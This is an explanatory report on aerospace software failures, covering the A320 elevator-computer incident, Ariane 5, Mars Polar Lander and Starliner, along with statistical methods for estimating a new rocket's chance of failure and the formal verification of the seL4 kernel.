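On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The movement lasted four or five seconds and probably happened during a switch from one elevator aileron computer to another, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau. These computers move control surfaces on the wings and tail. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent collection of US accident records, lists a height loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries.

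Four weeks later, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) informed airlines that one model of the computer was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. EASA and the FAA required the repair before the next passenger flight. The order affected around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Engineers could restore the previous version on most of them within a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104 as an update meant to protect against loss of control.

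Daniels explains that a high-energy particle can cause an upset, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, in a computer's memory or processor. Aircraft designers expect this and rely on other channels to outvote the corrupted one, or on the program to detect and repair the bad value. New code without these protections can make a computer more sensitive to radiation by turning a harmless upset into a failure. Daniels suspects that the L104 update added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, but calls this a guess. Daniels was surprised that an upset followed so soon after the update's release.

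The sun's role is also uncertain. Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?* quotes reports from the BBC and Space.com that solar radiation on 30 October was unremarkable. A particle from elsewhere in space could have had the same effect, since cosmic rays constantly reach aircraft at cruising height.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) replaced the emergency order. It kept the ban on L104 but allowed other approved versions besides the old one. It still called a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor" and gave no cause for it. The US investigation's record lists "a concern with ELAC software design" (the ELAC is the computer). Regulators accepted the same model of computer with the earlier software, so the update probably introduced the vulnerability, and the assessment of the update missed it. Investigators have not established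 whether a particle struck the computer, or whether the mistake was in the code or in its requirements.

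## Space missions that failed on first use of their software, 1996 to 2026

A rocket or planetary lander may get only one chance, and engineers can't rehearse the whole flight on the ground. Airlines can go back to the previous version when a software update misbehaves, as they did with the A320. Official inquiries into Ariane 5 in 1996, Mars Polar Lander in 1999 and Boeing's Starliner in 2019 blamed software that had passed its reviews and tests, though for Mars Polar Lander this is only the probable cause. In all three cases, the software went wrong during the normal, planned flight without a broken part triggering the failure.

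### Ariane 5

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up a little over 30 seconds after lift-off. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a routine that had no purpose in flight.

Ariane 5 sensed its movements with two guidance units, one in control and one on standby. Both ran the same program, almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned each unit's sensors while the rocket stood on the pad, and it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let engineers resume a countdown stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the project kept the routine, presumably to avoid changing software that worked.

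The failure then took six steps:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so a value that the routine calculated from this speed grew larger than it could have on the older rocket.
2. The program tried to convert the value to a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold numbers above 32,767. The value was too large, which caused an error.
3. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, so the standby unit stopped.
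4. Less than a tenth of a second later the unit in control stopped for the same reason, and sent out diagnostic data.
5. The main computer treated these data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, and the force of the air tore it apart.

The routine would have switched itself off about ten seconds later. The shutdown rule suited random hardware failures, where a healthy second unit can take over. But the two units ran the same program, as the Shuttle's four main computers did, so any fault in the program was present in both.

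The programmers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4's trajectory. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked that value against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the guidance unit's specification.

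This omission also weakened the tests, because a supplier tests equipment against its specification, and the specification didn't include the trajectory. The supplier could have put a unit on a turntable, fed it artificial acceleration signals for the planned flight and watched it shut down.

Simulations of the complete flight were another chance to find the fault. The project had planned to include the real guidance units, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. Its engineers argued that the units would already have passed their own tests, that the artificial signals were too imprecise for checking navigation accuracy, and that only a model could imitate a broken unit. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision was wrong, because engineers could have shown the accuracy by analysis and used the simulation to check whether the real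 units worked with the rest of the rocket.

The Board described a test using a turntable as quite expensive and one using only artificial signals as cheaper. After the accident, engineers ran the guidance software on a computer with the flight's actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way. This strongly supports the Board's claim that a test would have exposed the fault. The Board also recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct, which reversed the Ariane programme's assumption.

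### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. To save money, the project had decided not to transmit data during the descent, so nobody can be certain what happened. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by the Special Review Board of JPL, which managed the mission, called this decision defensible for a single project but not for a series of Mars landings, because it left later missions without evidence.

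Casani (2000), the board's chairman, described the probable cause in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground, so that the program could stop the engines at touchdown. A sensor could give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. The program accepted any signal that lasted for two consecutive readings, and tests on similar hardware showed that most false signals lasted that long.

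The program began checking for touchdown at a height of 40 metres and should have discarded any signals that arrived earlier. It kept them instead, so it would have stopped the engines as soon as the lander reached that height. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of 2.4.

Engineers knew about the false signals on Mars Polar Lander. According to Dr. Dobb's, the software was supposed to ignore them, but the written requirement did not describe them specifically and the programmers did not allow for them properly. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) reports that no test plan included a check that brief signals were harmless. Engineers also corrected some wiring after a full leg-deployment test but did not repeat the test. Repeating it with the flight software connected would very probably have exposed the fault.

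Reviewers also came close to finding the flaw. After NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, more than 50 senior engineers listed ways the landing could fail, including a premature touchdown signal. They had no further concerns after Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, described the software's design and testing to them, but the software did not behave as intended.

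The board attributed much of this to money. The project had to land on Mars for about half the cost of an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and many key technical areas each depended on one person. The project's policy was to replace some tests with analysis and modelling, which cost less. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reports an outside panel's estimate that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%. The board found that staff had too little time to consider the unintended effects of daily decisions, though a bigger budget would not have guaranteed that someone repeated the leg test.

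In its advice for the next lander, the board named at least five known software problems besides the touchdown fault that probably caused the loss, including one in the logic for opening the parachute and another in the logic for detecting the ground. Fixing the touchdown fault alone would therefore not have made the landing safe, though the board did not estimate how likely the other problems were to cause a crash.

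### Starliner's first orbital flight

Boeing's Starliner capsule, designed to take astronauts to the International Space Station, made its first orbital flight on 20 December 2019, with no crew aboard. About half an hour after lift-off, it was supposed to fire its engines to reach a stable orbit, but its software skipped the burn. *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2020) gives the account of four flight directors at the space centre that controlled the mission. The software timed the burn with a clock that should have started at lift-off. Starliner set this clock from the rocket's computer, but it read the time before the final countdown, when the rocket had not yet set the correct launch time. The clock was about 11 hours off, so when the capsule separated from the rocket, the software calculated that the time for the burn had already passed.

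Other parts of the software had cross-checks that might have caught such a mismatch, but this part did not. Ground controllers sent commands for a replacement burn, but radio interference delayed the commands, and the capsule fired its engines while pointing in an inefficient direction. It reached a safe orbit but used too much fuel to reach the station.

Engineers then searched the rest of the software for similar problems while the capsule was still in orbit. Before re-entry, the capsule had to release its service module, which would fire its own thrusters to move away. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* explains that the thruster controller had the thruster map for the whole spacecraft but not the one for the module alone. The module could have hit the capsule and damaged its heat shield. Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing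 A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software* quotes a member of NASA's safety panel who saw a "potential for catastrophic spacecraft failure". Engineers sent up a correction, and the capsule landed safely on 22 December.

Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said more thorough tests would have caught both faults. Boeing and the rocket's maker had simulated the launch together but ended the simulation when the capsule separated. Running it some minutes longer would have shown the missed burn. A full run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours, and the team had thought it more logical to test the mission in pieces. They also hadn't recognised how much depended on the clock, which the software used directly for only this one burn.

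Boeing missed the thruster fault because of a scheduling clash. When it tested that part of the software, the real controller was in New Mexico for engine tests, so engineers used an emulator, a program that imitates the device. The emulator had the wrong thruster map too. By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory, and engineers found the fault by running the same sequence on it. Waiting for the controller would have delayed the original test but required no new equipment.

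Mulholland denied that the team had taken shortcuts. But NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020), a notice that also covers Starliner, reports the investigators' early finding that Boeing's quality checks should or could have caught the faults at numerous points. In both cases, it adds, only action from the ground prevented the loss of the spacecraft. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) counts 80 final recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation. One calls for an end-to-end test before every flight, which ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020) describes as using the maximum amount of flight hardware.

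### What simulation can reveal

The potentially fatal faults on the Shuttle's first flight would have taken effect only if an engine failed at a particular moment, so even a realistic simulator would rarely have triggered them by chance. By contrast, the faults in Ariane 5, Mars Polar Lander and Starliner would each have caused a failure on every realistic run, or nearly every one, so a single faithful run of the planned mission could have exposed them. The planned mission is an obvious thing to test even without hindsight, so the difficulty of choosing the right test before an accident is a weaker excuse here.

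A short formula separates realism from repetition. Let f be the probability that a simulator correctly reproduces the condition that triggers a fault, and q the chance that the fault then causes a failure in one run. The chance that n independent runs expose it is:

f × [1 − (1 − q)^n]

More runs improve only the part in brackets, so if f is 90%, the chance of missing the fault never falls below 10%. As with code reviews, a second simulator helps much only if its weaknesses differ from the first one's. When q is close to 1, as it was for these faults, nearly all the benefit comes from making the simulator more realistic.

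Simulators share mistakes with the systems they test because people build both from the same understanding. A model of a guidance unit keeps sending correct measurements unless its programmers have thought of a reason for it to stop. Anyone who had thought of the overflow on Ariane 5 would probably have fixed the real unit. Reviews have a similar limit. The Aerospace Corporation's *Lessons from Mistakes* observes that reviews can check flight items only against known requirements.

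Using real equipment in tests avoids some of these shared mistakes but isn't always possible. No test bench can reproduce a rocket's sustained acceleration in every direction, so even a real guidance unit needs artificial signals. Dempsey and colleagues add that some components, such as motion sensors, contain software nearly as complex as the flight computer's, which makes a faithful model expensive. The simulator may also run an older version of the flight software than the one that will fly.

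The data can also differ between test and flight. In 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a wrong exponent in the software for its upper stage. Williams, Ross and Nieberding report in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that the tests had used default values instead of those entered for the flight. Their database covers 54 failures and other serious incidents, mostly involving rockets and spacecraft, and they name insufficient testing of the complete system as a major root cause. This is the judgement of experienced engineers about cases they selected, and they did not compare these projects with successful ones.

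Simulation is good at revealing unexpected interactions between parts that it models correctly. In one rehearsal of Starliner's return, a simulated failure meant that one step would not work, so controllers disabled it. They had not realised that this step also held back later commands until a certain event occurred. Without it, the spacecraft carried out those commands immediately, and the controllers had to undo some of its preparations for re-entry by hand. This unscripted situation arose because the simulator ran the flight software and the controllers were free to respond as they would on a real mission.

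### NASA's catalogue of software incidents

Three inquiries are too few to show which kinds of software failure are most common. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, 39 of them involving spacecraft or launch vehicles. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting the incidents. They included every credibly documented case in which software behaved unexpectedly, could perhaps have been written differently, and caused a serious loss, a delay or a close call, even if the ultimate cause was not a programming mistake. They also included a few well-known medical and commercial cases.

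| Prokop's judgement | Incidents out of 55 | Ariane 5 | Mars Polar Lander | Starliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software gave wrong output, rather than none | 47 (85%) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra code could have prevented it | 22 (40%) | No | Yes | No |
| Traditional programming mistake | 10 (18%) | Yes | No | No |
| Nobody could reasonably have known beforehand | 9 (16%) | No | No | No |
| A restart would have cleared it | 4 (7%) | No | No | No |

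A program that gives no output is fairly easy to detect with a simple timer. Wrong output is harder to recognise because it may look normal, and a restarted program will usually repeat the error. Prokop judged that a restart would have helped in three of the eight cases of silence but in only one of the 47 cases of wrong output. Restarts can also do harm, as in 2019, when they shut down the engine of the Israeli lunar lander Beresheet during its descent.

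The 40% for missing code includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations. F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line on their first overseas deployment, in 2007. Prokop doubts that anyone would have written a requirement about the date line in advance, and thinks a realistic test would have been a better way to find the fault. To find such gaps, Prokop recommends reserving some tests for abnormal situations and random inputs. Prokop also recommends separate tests for backup programs, and separate requirements, which the Shuttle's backup did not have.

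Prokop acknowledges that several of these classifications are subjective, and some are open to dispute. Ariane 5 and Starliner count as cases where extra code would not have helped, but protecting one more variable would have prevented Ariane 5's shutdown, and Starliner lacked a cross-check on its clock. Moving both to the other column would raise the share from 40% to 44%. The table's nine unforeseeable cases include the 737 MAX crashes, although Boeing had considered unintended MCAS activation and underestimated its effects.

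How the teams chose cases also affects the percentages. If a restart fixes a crashed computer within seconds, the mission usually continues and the event is unlikely to enter the catalogue. Restarts therefore probably help with more than 7% of all software failures, even if they seldom help with the serious ones. Silent failures may be under-represented for the same reason.

These percentages, including the 85% for wrong output, are shares of recorded incidents, not failure rates. The catalogue does not count the missions that went well, so it does not show whether its 55 incidents came from 100 missions or 100,000. It also mixes first uses with much later ones, such as the mistaken command that ended the Viking 1 mission six years after its landing on Mars. Calculating how often software fails on a first flight would require a list of all first flights, including the successful ones.

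## Putting a number on a new rocket's first flight, 2000 to 2026

A company that wants to launch a rocket from the United States normally has to estimate how likely the rocket is to fail. The FAA, which licenses commercial launches, uses this estimate to calculate the danger to people on the ground. Its limits, listed in *Safety Requirements* in the online federal regulations (eCFR), are an average of one casualty among the general public per 10,000 launches and a one in a million chance of any individual member of the public becoming a casualty.

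The expected number of casualties is roughly the chance of failure times the number expected if the rocket fails. With a 10% chance of failure, the limit allows one casualty per 1,000 failures. With a 40% chance, it allows one per 4,000. A rocket that will probably fail can therefore still get a licence if its debris would fall where there are almost no people.

If a rocket or stage has flown fewer than two times, the regulation requires an estimate that accounts for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". It doesn't specify which rockets belong in this reference class. After two flights, the estimate must account for the rocket's own record.

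### The FAA's baseline

In 2000 the FAA proposed assigning every rocket a 31% chance of failure on each of its first 15 flights and a 10% chance on each of the next 15. After that, the estimate would be based on the rocket's own record. The agency later judged this too rigid and published a more flexible method in its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005).

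A study for the guide covered first and second launches worldwide from 1980 to 2002. Developers that had never launched a rocket successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts, or 73%. Experienced developers, defined as those that had already produced a rocket with an estimated failure probability of 33% or less, failed in 5 of 18, or 28%.

Samples this small are compatible with a wide range of true rates, so the guide takes the upper end of a confidence interval as its baseline. If k of n flights failed, the baseline is the failure rate p at which there would be only a 20% chance of seeing k failures or fewer:

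sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.20

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n flights fail. A matching lower limit leaves another 20% on the other side, so the interval between the two limits has 60% confidence.

Experienced developers had 5 failures in 18 first flights, so k is 5 and n is 18. If p were 28%, the chance of five or fewer failures would be 62%, so p must be higher. At 35% the chance is 36%, and at 40% it is 21%. The equation holds when p is just over 40%. For newcomers, who had 8 failures in 11 first flights, the same calculation gives a p of 86%.

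These baselines are deliberately pessimistic because an estimate that is too low could endanger people. The FAA could adjust them, for example if a developer's quality control was unusually good or bad. Two outside teams reviewed the method and judged it technically valid. One noted that it did not fully follow classical statistics, but thought no method could with so little relevant data.

From the third flight, the guide's standard method used only the rocket's own record and took the midpoint of the interval instead of the top. Two successes gave a 28% chance of failure on the third flight, one success and one failure gave 50%, and two failures gave 72%. If a newcomer's first two launches succeeded, its estimated chance of failure would therefore fall from 86% to 28%, the same as for an experienced developer with that record. That is a very large change to base on two flights, since even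 a rocket that fails 73% of the time has about a 7% chance of succeeding twice in a row.

### A lower figure from NASA

Robert Cross of NASA and William Vesely, who had retired from NASA, found a much lower rate in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018). They looked at the first two flights of new US rockets from experienced developers between 1980 and 2017 and counted 15 failures in 151 attempts, or about 10%.

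Luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap between this and the FAA's 28%. If experienced developers failed 10% of the time, the chance of five or more failures in 18 flights would be only about 3%. The FAA's count also differs in covering the whole world and an earlier period, and in using a looser test of experience than Cross and Vesely, who require at least five successful launches.

The biggest difference is what counts as a new rocket. Cross and Vesely include any model with a significant change, such as a new engine, a different upper stage or another arrangement of strap-on boosters. Their list has nine versions of the Atlas 5 alone, each with its own first flight. The FAA allowed analysts to treat versions built around the same core booster as a single rocket.

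Including modified models can lower the average a good deal. In an invented example, if 30 of the 151 flights were of completely new designs and failed 28% of the time, and the other 121 were of modified models and failed 5.5% of the time, the average would be 10%. This effect is why 10% is probably too low for a rocket that an experienced company designs from scratch. It is a more suitable starting point for a new version of a proven rocket.

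### Credit for flights that never happened

A rocket with many engines has more ways to fail than one with few. Cross and Vesely therefore also calculated a failure rate for each kind of part and combined the rates for an imaginary rocket with two stages, five liquid engines and two solid boosters. If the parts fail independently, this rocket has a 13.4% chance of failure, above the 10% average because it is more complex than most.

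They then reduced the figure to reflect what the developer had done before the first flight. They treated a part that had benefited from good engineering, testing or earlier use as if it had already flown some number of times without failing.

| Part | Failures in first two flights | Number on the example rocket | Chance of failure, no credit | Flights credited | Chance of failure, with credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
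| Avionics (electronics and software) | 2 of 151 | 1 | 1.3% | 0 | 1.3% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 of 203 | 3 | 2.9% | 0 | 2.9% |
| Solid boosters | 1 of 161 | 2 | 1.2% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Upper-stage engines | 3 of 148 | 2 | 4.0% | 5 | 0.5% |
| Separation of stages | 3 of 220 | 1 | 1.4% | 0 | 1.4% |
| Separation of the nose fairing | 3 of 149 | 1 | 2.0% | 0 | 2.0% |
| Systems that swivel the engines | 1 of 512 | 7 | 1.4% | 5 for some | 0.9% |
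| Whole rocket | 15 of 151 | | 13.4% | | 9.0% |

The avionics get no credit, because the software would be unique to the new rocket and both hardware and software had caused failures before. As the other risks shrink, the avionics' share of the total rises from about 9% to 14%.

The amount of credit is largely a matter of judgement. For the whole rocket, an average development programme gets no credit, which leaves the estimate at 13.4%. A programme that finds and corrects every latent fault gets credit for ten flights, which lowers the estimate to 1.3%. Cross and Vesely want developers to document their reasons for any credit, but flight records can't show how many flights a year of ground testing is worth.

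The example is also weaker evidence for testing and review than it may appear, because the fall from 13.4% to 9.0% comes from reusing hardware already proven on other rockets. The credit for reuse also assumes that the old experience still applies on the new rocket, which was not true of Ariane 5's guidance software.

Even real flights may deserve less credit than Cross and Vesely give them. In their figures, one successful flight cuts the whole rocket's chance of failure from 13.4% to 7.0%, and ten cut it to 1.3%. A Bayesian calculation gives these results if the base rate gets only about as much weight as one flight. The FAA's table gives 7% after ten successes, more than five times as high. An assessor who credits ground work as worth ten flights is therefore making two strong claims, that the work was as good as ten flights and that ten flights would have reduced the risk that much.

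### How much of the risk is software

Avionics failed on 2 of the 151 flights (1.3%), causing 2 of the 15 failures. Avionics includes both electronics and software, so software caused at most 13% of the failures. Engines and separation systems caused most of the rest. Using the 10% figure as a failure rate for new software would therefore probably overstate the danger several times over.

The 1.3% rests on only two failures, so the true rate could be as high as about 4% (one-sided 95% limit). Many of the 151 flights probably used avionics that had flown on a closely related model, so the rate for completely new flight software may be higher. Cross and Vesely may have listed a software fault under another part if the failure appeared there. Ariane 5 is missing because the figures cover only US rockets. The FAA's guide doesn't break down newcomers' failures by part, and those failures may have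 had a different mix of causes.

Like aviation rules, US launch rules regulate how companies develop software, but they set no target failure rate for the software itself. The regulations in eCFR require a company to identify any software that could endanger the public, check that the software's safety requirements are complete and correct, and make sure nobody approves their own work. A team independent of the developers must test the most critical programs.

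### Risks that nobody has listed

Engineers can also estimate the risk from the design. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the ways they could lose the vehicle, estimate the probability of each and add the probabilities. These assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, and Cross and Vesely write that an average rocket's first flight can be ten times as risky.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* is a NASA-funded study by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett of how large an allowance is reasonable for risks the list leaves out. Unknown risks are those nobody has thought of, and underappreciated risks are those engineers know about but consider much less likely than they are. Both Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks. Engineers already knew that the booster seals could fail in the cold and that falling foam could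 damage the vehicle.

The allowance is a multiple of the calculated risk and is added to it, so a multiple of 4 makes the total five times the calculated risk. The third column below applies each multiple to a calculated risk of 1 in 500.

| Circumstances | Extra risk, as a multiple of the calculated risk | A calculated 1 in 500 becomes | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | 1 in 500 | Several launch vehicles |
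| Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, familiar technology | About 1 | 1 in 250 | Delta |
| Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least as important as safety | About 2 | 1 in 167 | Atlas |
| Strong time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, new technology | About 4 | 1 in 100 | Space Shuttle |
| Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, very new technology | Up to 9 | 1 in 50 | Soyuz and Molniya |

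Benjamin and colleagues consider the risk missing from the calculation to be typically 4 times the calculated risk for complex systems with little or no operating experience. The true risk would then be 5 times the calculated risk, so a programme that wanted a true risk of no more than 1 in 100 would need a calculated risk of no more than 1 in 500.

The Shuttle figure compares two risk calculations, one using everything engineers eventually learned and the other leaving out what the two accidents revealed. Just before the 25th flight, the first gave about five times the risk of the second. Nuclear power provides a rough check from another industry. By the end of 2012, three core-melt accidents had occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000 reactor-years, whereas the first detailed risk assessment had predicted one per 20,000.

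These multiples are useful as a warning but imprecise. Most rows depend on one or two programmes, and the Shuttle and nuclear figures depend on two and three accidents respectively. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of calculating the rockets' early failure rates give significantly different results. They intend the multiples only for a full assessment that agrees with experience of similar systems, not for one that deliberately leaves out important risks.

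Their launch data also suggest that the extra risk lasts well beyond the first flight. Among 19 families of launch vehicle that entered service between 1957 and 1998, 5 first launches failed, or 26%. For the 15 families with at least five launches, 21 of the 75 earliest launches (five per family) failed, or 28%. The failure rate over all 3,665 launches was about 7%. In the four programmes they examined closely, the risk took about 40 flights to halve. Cross and Vesely's estimate halves after one flight, partly because it assumes the flight succeeds.

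### Developers who expect early failures

Some companies launch prototypes early, expect to lose several and use the failures to find faults. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a 2025 draft of new guidance, notes that developers who take this "fail fast, fail forward" approach generally have more failures in their first flights than traditional US government programmes, which try to correct weaknesses before launch. Companies should therefore consider their development approach when choosing similar rockets for comparison. Relevant evidence includes the standards a rocket meets, how thoroughly its makers tested it, and whether it carries people, a valuable satellite or only a demonstration payload.

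The difference in failure rates fits the idea that work before launch reduces surprises. It isn't a controlled comparison, though, because a company that can afford to lose a prototype may also choose a more ambitious design.

In the draft's worked example, 19 of 67 early flights of new rockets by new operators failed, or 28%. The FAA divided the operators into three groups by whether they had built a rocket before and whether the new one used a brand-new engine. In the highest-risk group, 10 of 14 flights failed, or 71%. In the other two, 4 of 27 and 5 of 26 failed, rates close enough that the FAA treats those groups as statistically indistinguishable. A forecaster who used the overall 28% for every newcomer would be far too optimistic about the highest-risk group and too pessimistic about the rest.

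The FAA now prefers to use Bayesian inference to combine a rocket's own flight record with those of similar rockets, rather than use the 2005 table, which ignored prior information about the vehicle or its operator. The method in the example adds half a failure and half a success to the record. The highest-risk group had 10 failures in 14 flights, so its estimated chance of failure is 10.5 ÷ 15, or 70%. If a rocket from this group then succeeded on its first two flights, and all 14 earlier flights kept their full weight, its estimated chance of failing on the third would be 10.5 ÷ 17, or 62%, compared with 28% under the 2005 table.

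Software changes receive less attention than hardware changes. Under the draft, a major change to a rocket's structure or engines can make its earlier flights irrelevant, but "refining guidance algorithms" is a minor change that should leave them relevant. This rule is probably reasonable for the whole rocket, since avionics cause few failures. It would be a poor rule for the software alone, because small changes introduced some of the Shuttle's most troublesome faults.

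The FAA asked for comments on its draft *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025) by 24 September 2025. The guidance appears to be still a draft in December 2026. Even in its final form it would not be legally binding, unlike the regulation behind it, which has covered all US commercial launch licences since March 2026, according to the FAA (2026). That autumn, the government proposed eight changes to the launch rules. ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* describes five of them, and *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026) covers the other three and mentions plans for a larger overhaul in 2027. As these sources describe the proposals, none would change the rule for rockets with fewer than two flights.

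### Counting recent first flights

On 22 May 2026, SpaceX launched the first Version 3 of Starship, its largest rocket. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reports that the upper stage reached its planned splashdown area in the Indian Ocean despite an engine problem. The booster failed to restart all the engines it needed for its return, cut the burn short, and hit the Gulf of Mexico hard. The FAA classified the flight as a mishap and ordered an investigation.

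Whether this was a failed first flight depends on the counting rule. One possible rule, close to the FAA's draft, would count a major new version as a new rocket, and a flight as a failure if the vehicle did not complete every planned phase. Under that rule, Version 3 failed on its first flight. Under a rule that included only completely new designs, the launch would not count, because it was Starship's 12th. If new versions counted but success required only that the upper stage reach its target, this would be a successful first flight. A failure rate for the new rockets of 2023 to 2026 could therefore change substantially with the rule, especially as more boosters try to return, which adds phases to complete.

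Early reports did not establish whether software contributed to the booster's problem, so a count of failed flights would still not show how many new flight programs had failed.

Public safety depends more on what happens after a failure than on how the failure is classified. The rules in eCFR require a highly reliable system to end the flight if a foreseeable failure could cause an average of more than one casualty per 100 failures. The system's onboard and ground portions must each have a design reliability of 99.9%, with 95% confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, though the regulation also relies on design and analysis. The rocket may be hundreds of times more likely to fail than this system.

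A rocket stopped in flight still leaves debris. ProPublica's *We're too close to the debris* (2026) reports that three of Starship's five launches in 2025 ended in unexpected explosions, two of which dropped burning debris across busy air routes. No aircraft was hit, but one with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel and had to cross a debris zone to reach an airport. In 2022 the FAA had predicted that Starship launches would have a "minor or minimal" effect on air traffic.

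## Mathematical proof of programs and what it leaves uncertain, 2009 to 2026

Cross and Vesely gave a new rocket's avionics no credit for work done before the first flight. Mathematical proof most deserves such credit, because it covers every possible input, while even a very long test tries only some. Proving a program correct requires a formal statement of what it should do, a model of the machine that runs it, and an argument that the program meets the statement on that machine. A second program, called a proof checker, then checks every step.

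### A four-line example

This program takes money out of a bank account:

```
withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount ≤ balance:
        return balance − amount
    return balance
```

Suppose the bank wants to prevent overdrafts. The formal requirement is that if the balance is at least zero before a withdrawal, it is at least zero afterwards. The proof has two cases. If the amount is no larger than the balance, subtracting it leaves at least zero. If the amount is larger, the program returns the old balance, which was already at least zero.

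Suppose a customer with a balance of 50 withdraws −100. The program subtracts −100, which leaves a balance of 150. The proof is still valid, since 150 is above zero, but the statement it proved left out that a withdrawal should never increase the balance. Adding that requirement makes the proof fail for negative amounts, which reveals the fault, but someone has to think of adding it.

The proof also assumed that numbers have no size limit. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can't hold anything above 2,147,483,647, and on most machines a larger result wraps round to a negative number. Withdrawing −2 billion from a balance of 2 billion would then leave a balance of about −295 million. On such a machine even the original statement is false, and an attempt to prove it using a model of 32-bit arithmetic would have failed. Ariane 5 was lost because a number was too large for its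 format.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault there can undermine every other program. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to the machine's own instructions.

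The team wrote the specification at two levels. The abstract one describes what each operation does but not how. For example, it lets the kernel run any ready task next, while the detailed one requires a search in order of priority. The team proved that the detailed specification does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed one allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, gets stuck in a loop or follows an invalid pointer, even if the programs running on it are malicious.

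Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including 9 for tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

Before the team began proving the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 faults in it. The proof uncovered another 144, bringing the total to 160, or about 18 per thousand lines, which is ordinary for code that only its programmers have tested. Many of the 144 were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but many could also have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The earlier proof, between the two specifications, had led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them to correct faults in the design or its algorithms.

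The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. It also excluded 1,200 lines of start-up code, leaving 7,500 lines of C verified, according to the project's page at Trustworthy Systems. The proof might therefore have missed a fault like the one that stopped the Shuttle's first launch attempt, which could arise only at start-up. Later work reduced these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the compiled program matches the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

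Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the proof shows only that the code has exactly the same faults as the specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code and easier to reason about, and that the proof rules out whole classes of fault. This is a good answer for a kernel, whose job engineers can describe precisely, but a weaker one for a system like Mars Polar Lander, where the written requirement did not describe the false signals the program had to ignore.

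### CompCert under random testing

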